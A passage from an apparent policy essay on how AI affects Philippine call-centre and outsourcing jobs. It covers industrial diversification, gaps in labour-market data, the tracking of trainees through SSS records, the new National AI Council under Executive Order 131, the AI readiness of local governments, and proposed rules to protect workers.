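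Harder work is not necessarily safer, either. Lim's confidence that AI lacks judgement and critical thinking now looks misplaced, and Jason Furman's thought experiment about a smaller White House staff concerned economic analysis, so financial analysis looks the least secure of the services on Punongbayan's list. Healthcare administration may last longer where a client wants a named person to be responsible for a patient's records. AMRO also warns that uneven adoption of AI could widen the gap between traditional outsourcing workers and higher-skilled professionals.

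### Building other industries

Punongbayan does not recommend new industries in his commentary, and his pandemic columns on relief do not take up the question. Other economists at his school have addressed it. Ramon Clarete, a former dean, told a PIDS forum, apparently in the late 2010s, that outsourcing was mostly "low end" contact-centre work and that the country would lose jobs to automation if it did nothing. Economists at the forum also thought that the sector alone would not reduce poverty much. The forum report cites a 2017 UN study that estimated 89% of BPO workers were at risk of automation. The industry has added hundreds of thousands of jobs since then, so such figures do not reliably predict when jobs will be lost.

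Hal Hill, an Australian economist who spoke at the same event, said services had done better than factories because outsourcing exports do not pass through ports and because the minimum wage, which he thought held manufacturing back, matters less to firms that already pay above it. In *Invigorating manufacturing*, the economist Cielito Habito rejects the idea that the country did well to skip industrialisation, as a gifted child might skip a grade. He says the Philippines was a laggard that missed its chance because of earlier inward-looking policies.

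The most detailed comparison is in Tsang's (2025) *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines*, written for AMRO. Tsang used input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate the domestic income and imports generated by one more peso of demand for each industry. If a matrix A holds the inputs needed for each peso of output, meeting final demand f takes total output of (I − A)⁻¹f, which includes what suppliers and their suppliers must produce.

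In the 2022 tables, IT-BPM and finance generate more domestic income per peso than manufacturing and draw in fewer imports. In a hypothetical example, 85 of every 100 pesos a call centre earns stay in the country, while an electronics plant keeps 40 and spends 60 on foreign parts. The plant would have to export about 213 pesos' worth of goods to replace the domestic income from 100 pesos of calls. Manufacturing as it now operates would therefore have to export more than outsourcing does to generate the same domestic income.

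Tsang nevertheless wants the country to build up manufacturing while it upgrades outsourcing. His multipliers measure pesos rather than jobs, and he argues that stable wage work for vulnerable groups is harder to create without factories that can employ large numbers of people. He blames manufacturing's weakness on high logistics, electricity and compliance costs, and recommends industrial clusters, better transport and reliable power. These changes take years, and would probably help people who never qualified for call-centre work more than college-educated agents who are laid off soon.

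Food processing is one of the more promising branches in Tsang's results, because it buys heavily from domestic suppliers. This gives some support to an argument Joshua Vargas made in Rappler in March 2023, when he was a final-year student at Yale-NUS College in Singapore. He argued for diversifying across several sectors, and especially for modernising agriculture, so that workers could earn a decent living without depending on foreign firms looking for the lowest cost. He called these steps a "humble assessment" and did not estimate their cost.

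High-technology manufacturing has more official momentum. The Philippines and the United States plan a 1,619-hectare zone for AI and semiconductors at New Clark City, north of Manila, under a US-led initiative called Pax Silica. In Manila Bulletin's *Philippines must do more than host AI, chip investments under Pax Silica* (2026), Annette Balaoing-Pelkmans of the UP School of Economics warns that the zone could become another enclave. Electronics has been a leading export for decades, yet most of the work is still assembly and testing. She finds more local capability than people assume, for example in equipment design and medical devices, but says that firms lack long-term finance and that government support is fragmented.

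She wants the government to negotiate for technology transfer and local suppliers before the terms of Pax Silica are settled, and to be an early customer for Filipino products. Some locally developed medical devices have passed clinical testing but cost more than imports because nobody has yet bought them in large quantities. Her paper also bears on Punongbayan's question about what workers should train for, because she argues that more technical training may achieve little unless firms are ready to employ and keep the people who complete it, and many skilled Filipino engineers already leave for better jobs abroad.

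## Government data, coordination and capacity

Punongbayan's training proposal would require government agencies to identify which jobs beginners can no longer get, agree with employers on the skills applicants lack, track trainees after a course ends and change the course if the results are poor. In his Straits Times commentary, he does not assess whether the government is ready to do any of this. The evidence from elsewhere is mostly discouraging, although President Marcos created a national AI council two days after the commentary appeared.

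### Finding out which jobs are shrinking

Punongbayan warns that industry totals cannot isolate AI's effect, and he wants policymakers to look at the opportunities open to new entrants. A rough calculation shows that total employment can grow while far fewer beginners are hired. If 60% of contact-centre agents leave their employer each year, an industry of 1.65 million needs about a million replacements, plus 60,000 more people to grow as it did in 2025. Many of these recruits move from one call centre to another. If beginners' share of hires fell from 50% to 40% (invented figures), about 105,000 fewer beginners would be hired, and the industry would still report 60,000 more jobs.

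To detect such a fall, officials would need counts of hires by age and experience, and separate counts of departures. Firms have this information in their payroll systems. IBPAP already surveys its members about AI and could ask them for it.

The government's main data source is the Labor Force Survey, in which interviewers ask households who is working and in what occupation. It includes people missing from company records, such as freelancers and graduates who have never had a job. But the sample is too small to follow young people in one industry closely. The 80,000 employed people in the October 2022 survey would include about 2,400 BPO workers (3%), of whom perhaps 480 would be under 25 if a fifth are that young.

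For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a count of n people is roughly 1.96/√n, which is 9% when n is 480. The margin on the change between two separate surveys is √2 times as large, or about 13%. If the number of young BPO workers fell by 11%, as young people's employment did in the most exposed American occupations, statisticians could not rule out chance. Even for the whole industry, the margin on a change is nearly 6%, more than the growth reported for 2025. Pooling four surveys of this size would halve the margins but delay the estimate.

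Headline unemployment is even less informative about AI's effect on jobs. Ayeng reported in November that the number of unemployed Filipinos had risen by more than 900,000 in a month, bringing the unemployment rate to 5.4%. AI in outsourcing could explain that rise only if nearly half the industry's workers had lost their jobs within the month.

Occupation categories also hide changes in the work. An agent who used to reset passwords and now handles only disputed bills is still a customer-service agent in the statistics. Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026) reported that Alexis Antoniades said at a roundtable of government researchers that the country needs data on where people work and "what type of tasks they do", in addition to whether they have a job. He also had in mind people who moderate content or label images and videos for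 AI companies, whom ordinary job categories could easily miss. A cheap first step would be to add a few questions to the Labor Force Survey about which tasks software has taken over in the past year.

Without such data, officials have to rely on forecasts and small surveys, which are easy to misread. People Matters reported a World Bank estimate that 35% to 37% of Philippine jobs are at risk of displacement. That is close to the third of workers the IMF researchers classed as highly exposed, so it may include many whom AI would help. Labor Secretary Bienvenido Laguesma admitted in June 2024 that AI was replacing some Filipino workers (Cabato, 2024, *Filipinos losing jobs to AI, says DOLE chief*). The labour department's later survey found that 6% of firms had cut staff because of AI, but the share of jobs lost could be quite different because one large call centre can employ more people than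 hundreds of small companies.

It would make sense to start collecting data from the firms that use AI most. According to PIDS's *PH businesses lag in AI adoption despite digital access*, only 14.9% of firms use AI tools, and most of these are large urban companies, particularly in information technology and outsourcing. Officials would learn more about entry-level work from monthly reports by a few hundred such employers than from a sparse survey of the whole economy.

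The SSS may already have much of the data needed. Employers pay contributions for each worker, so the SSS could count people under 25 whose first contribution came from an outsourcing firm. Its records would be the nearest Philippine equivalent to the payroll records used in the American study that Punongbayan cites. They would miss freelancers who do not contribute, and they would not show what tasks the recruits do. A fall in the number of recruits would also not prove that AI was the cause, since American restrictions on offshoring could produce the same pattern. Comparing firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it late would help separate the two causes.

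### Following trainees after the course

Punongbayan wants figures on placement, retention and earnings, and the cheapest way to collect them is probably to match trainees' names with SSS contributions six and twelve months after a course. If the organisers had chosen trainees by lottery, the same match would cover the applicants who were not selected.

Contribution records don't show raises above the salary ceiling, because contributions stop rising there. A worker who moves from a well-paid job as an agent to a better-paid one in claims may therefore appear to have gained nothing. Tax records would fill that gap, but to link them to training records, agencies would have to share sensitive information and comply with the Data Privacy Act of 2012. Publishing only totals for each course would reduce the risk to individuals.

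Good tracking is of little use if nobody can act on the results. A course that places few people in jobs in its first year should change before the next intake, so the agency responsible needs authority to move money and replace course material without waiting for a new annual budget. The government's business advisers proposed giving the Commission on Higher Education 650 million pesos for AI courses at universities from 2027, almost as much as the 740 million approved for outsourcing workers and students in 2025. Esguerra (2026), in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*, mentions no condition that graduates find jobs. Such a condition would be the simplest way to put Punongbayan's idea into practice.

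### The new national council

National AI policy developed slowly and in several departments at once. In early 2025, *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* listed weak infrastructure, gaps in technical expertise and "fragmented governance frameworks" among the barriers to using AI well. Uy, Libre and colleagues (2025) wrote the note while working for the planning agency, NEDA, but it gives their own views. That March, Arsenio Balisacan, the planning secretary, said the country "urgently" needed a national approach. NEDA also quoted him on the need to prepare workers for the transition.

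Marcos approved a National AI Strategy two months later. The Department of Science and Technology had drafted it, and workforce was one of its five areas, according to the Presidential Communications Office. In February 2026 the department opened a national centre for AI research. Franz de Leon, who heads the department's technology institute, said in DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program* (2026) that the problem had been continuity rather than ambition, because earlier projects too often depended on temporary funding or particular teams. Training schemes that Congress funds for a year or two can easily have the same problem.

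By August 2026 the business advisers were complaining that the strategy's implementation was fragmented. They asked for a single task force of government agencies, companies, universities and others, with education and workforce development among its responsibilities.

Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November, 20 months after Balisacan's call for urgency. The order adopts a national framework for governing AI and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council reporting directly to the president. The Executive Secretary, the president's chief administrative official, chairs the council, and the planning secretary is vice chair. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) lists the framework's four areas as ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and enabling resources. Notimérica's *El presidente filipino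 ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026) reported that the council will also coordinate and supervise the government's other AI initiatives. The presidential press officer, Claire Castro, said the aim was "unified direction".

A council this close to the president could settle disputes between departments, which is an improvement. It could, for instance, order the SSS and the training agency TESDA to match their records. But it will not run courses itself. *AI governance framework coming* reported that the science department and the Department of Information and Communications Technology would keep running AI programmes, while TESDA and the labour department deal with most of the workers Punongbayan has in mind. His proposal also requires employers to say precisely which skills they lack. Because the council is an inter-agency body, IBPAP and individual firms would need a regular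 way to report those gaps to it.

The order is also easier to undo than a law, and the next president, who takes office in mid-2028, could revoke it. BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation* reported that a think tank in the House of Representatives had recommended an executive order as a temporary measure until Congress legislates.

Congress had about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate by June 2026, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). One of the earliest, House Bill 13, would set up a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence and address job displacement. Policy Observatory's *HB 00013* (2025) lists it as pending since July 2025. In May 2026, legislators, academics, industry experts and civil society groups met at the University of the Philippines to discuss a broader AI Development and Regulation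 Act. Florano, Marfil and colleagues (2026) wrote up the discussion in *Shaping the Blueprint* to inform the final text of the bill, which did not yet have a number.

The Senate bill would place the proposed AI council under the science department, while the House bills would place it under the information and communications department. Marcos has now put his own council above both departments. Unless Congress adapts its bills, the country could end up with two national AI councils, leaving responsibility for AI fragmented.

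### Local governments

Displaced workers will look for help near home, and local governments run the public employment offices that match jobseekers with vacancies. Local governments' capacity therefore matters even if national agencies fully agree with one another.

The PIDS paper *How Ready Are LGUs for AI Adoption?* (Quimba, Caboverde and Salazar, 2025) assessed local governments using an AI Readiness Index and interviews with local officials. Scores were around 30 to 35 out of 100, according to Manila Bulletin's *LGUs lag in AI readiness despite digital push* (2025). The researchers found shortages of staff with computing and AI skills, poor internet connections to end users and very small budgets for digital work. Metro Manila did much better than several other regions. "The intent is there, but the implementation and budget allocation are not," Francis Mark Quimba told a PIDS webinar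 in April 2026.

The index measures whether local governments are ready to use AI in their own services, not whether they can help a laid-off agent. An employment office can use a telephone and a good list of vacancies to find someone a job. But an office without computer staff or a reliable connection will struggle to keep that list current or report what happened to the people it placed. Agents in provincial cities could then get worse help than agents in Manila. De Leon's *AI readiness gaps in LGUs risk more inequalities, PIDS warns* reports the institute's more general concern that uneven readiness may reinforce regional inequality.

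Quimba and colleagues also note that local politicians have an incentive to favour essential services, which bring them quick rewards, over digital systems, which take years to show benefits. Tracking trainees is also slow to bring political rewards. A mayor gets credit for opening a training centre, but very little for finding out a year later that its graduates are out of work. Separate national funding for tracking would make it harder to neglect.

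International rankings are a poor measure of these practical abilities. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index combines measures of digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. A government could raise its country's score by improving broadband and still not know how many entry-level workers call centres hired last month.

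### Rules for AI at work

Punongbayan gives workers' organisations no part in deciding what training should cover. The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), a group of call-centre workers, wants the government to regulate AI in the workplace and require employers to tell workers how AI affects their jobs. In his commentary, Punongbayan takes no position on such rules.

BIEN's demand would help with Punongbayan's proposal. Agents are often the first to know which questions a chatbot has taken over and which ones it sends back unresolved. Workers in the labour department's study also reported worries about job security and mental health, which headcounts don't measure. If employers had to send the labour department a copy of each notice they gave workers, officials would also have early warning of which entry-level tasks were disappearing.

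Two pending bills, House Bills 2827 and 3195, may give workers some protection. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) notes that they list five AI rights, which Rappler's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes. The most relevant are a right to know that an AI system is in use, with a clear explanation of its outcomes, and a right to a human alternative when it fails. A call centre agent whose calls are scored by software might be able to demand an explanation under the first right. But that right is written for users of AI systems, and it would not clearly oblige a call centre to warn its agents that a chatbot will do half their work next year.

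The House bills on the council are more specific about job losses than the Senate bill, which calls for "appropriate mechanisms" to protect workers. The House bills would require the labour department to create a Job Displacement Program to give affected workers immediate help and find them new jobs. Workers made redundant by AI would receive unemployment benefits and separation pay that rises with their length of service. A separate AI Board could investigate violations and impose fines. The proposed council would have seats for an ethicist, a psychologist, a robotics specialist and a citizens' representative, among others, but Rappler's list includes no seat for a trade unionist or a labour economist. The president could appoint one as an additional expert.

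Officials have been more willing to state principles than to accept BIEN's specific demand. At the PIDS webinar, the labour department's Chelsea Nicole Pineda said that AI should complement human work and "not replace individual workers within enterprises". Taken literally, that principle would prohibit much of the automation companies buy AI for. A duty to inform workers is far more modest, since employers would still decide whether to automate.

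Employers would still have reasonable objections. A foreign client may treat its automation plans as confidential, and the Philippine contractor may not know them. Firms also change their software so often that a notice for every new tool would soon become paperwork that nobody reads. A narrower rule could require notice only when a firm expects AI to take over a whole category of work or lead it to hire fewer beginners. Call centres could comply without naming their clients, and the labour department would learn about the openings that Punongbayan wants it to watch.
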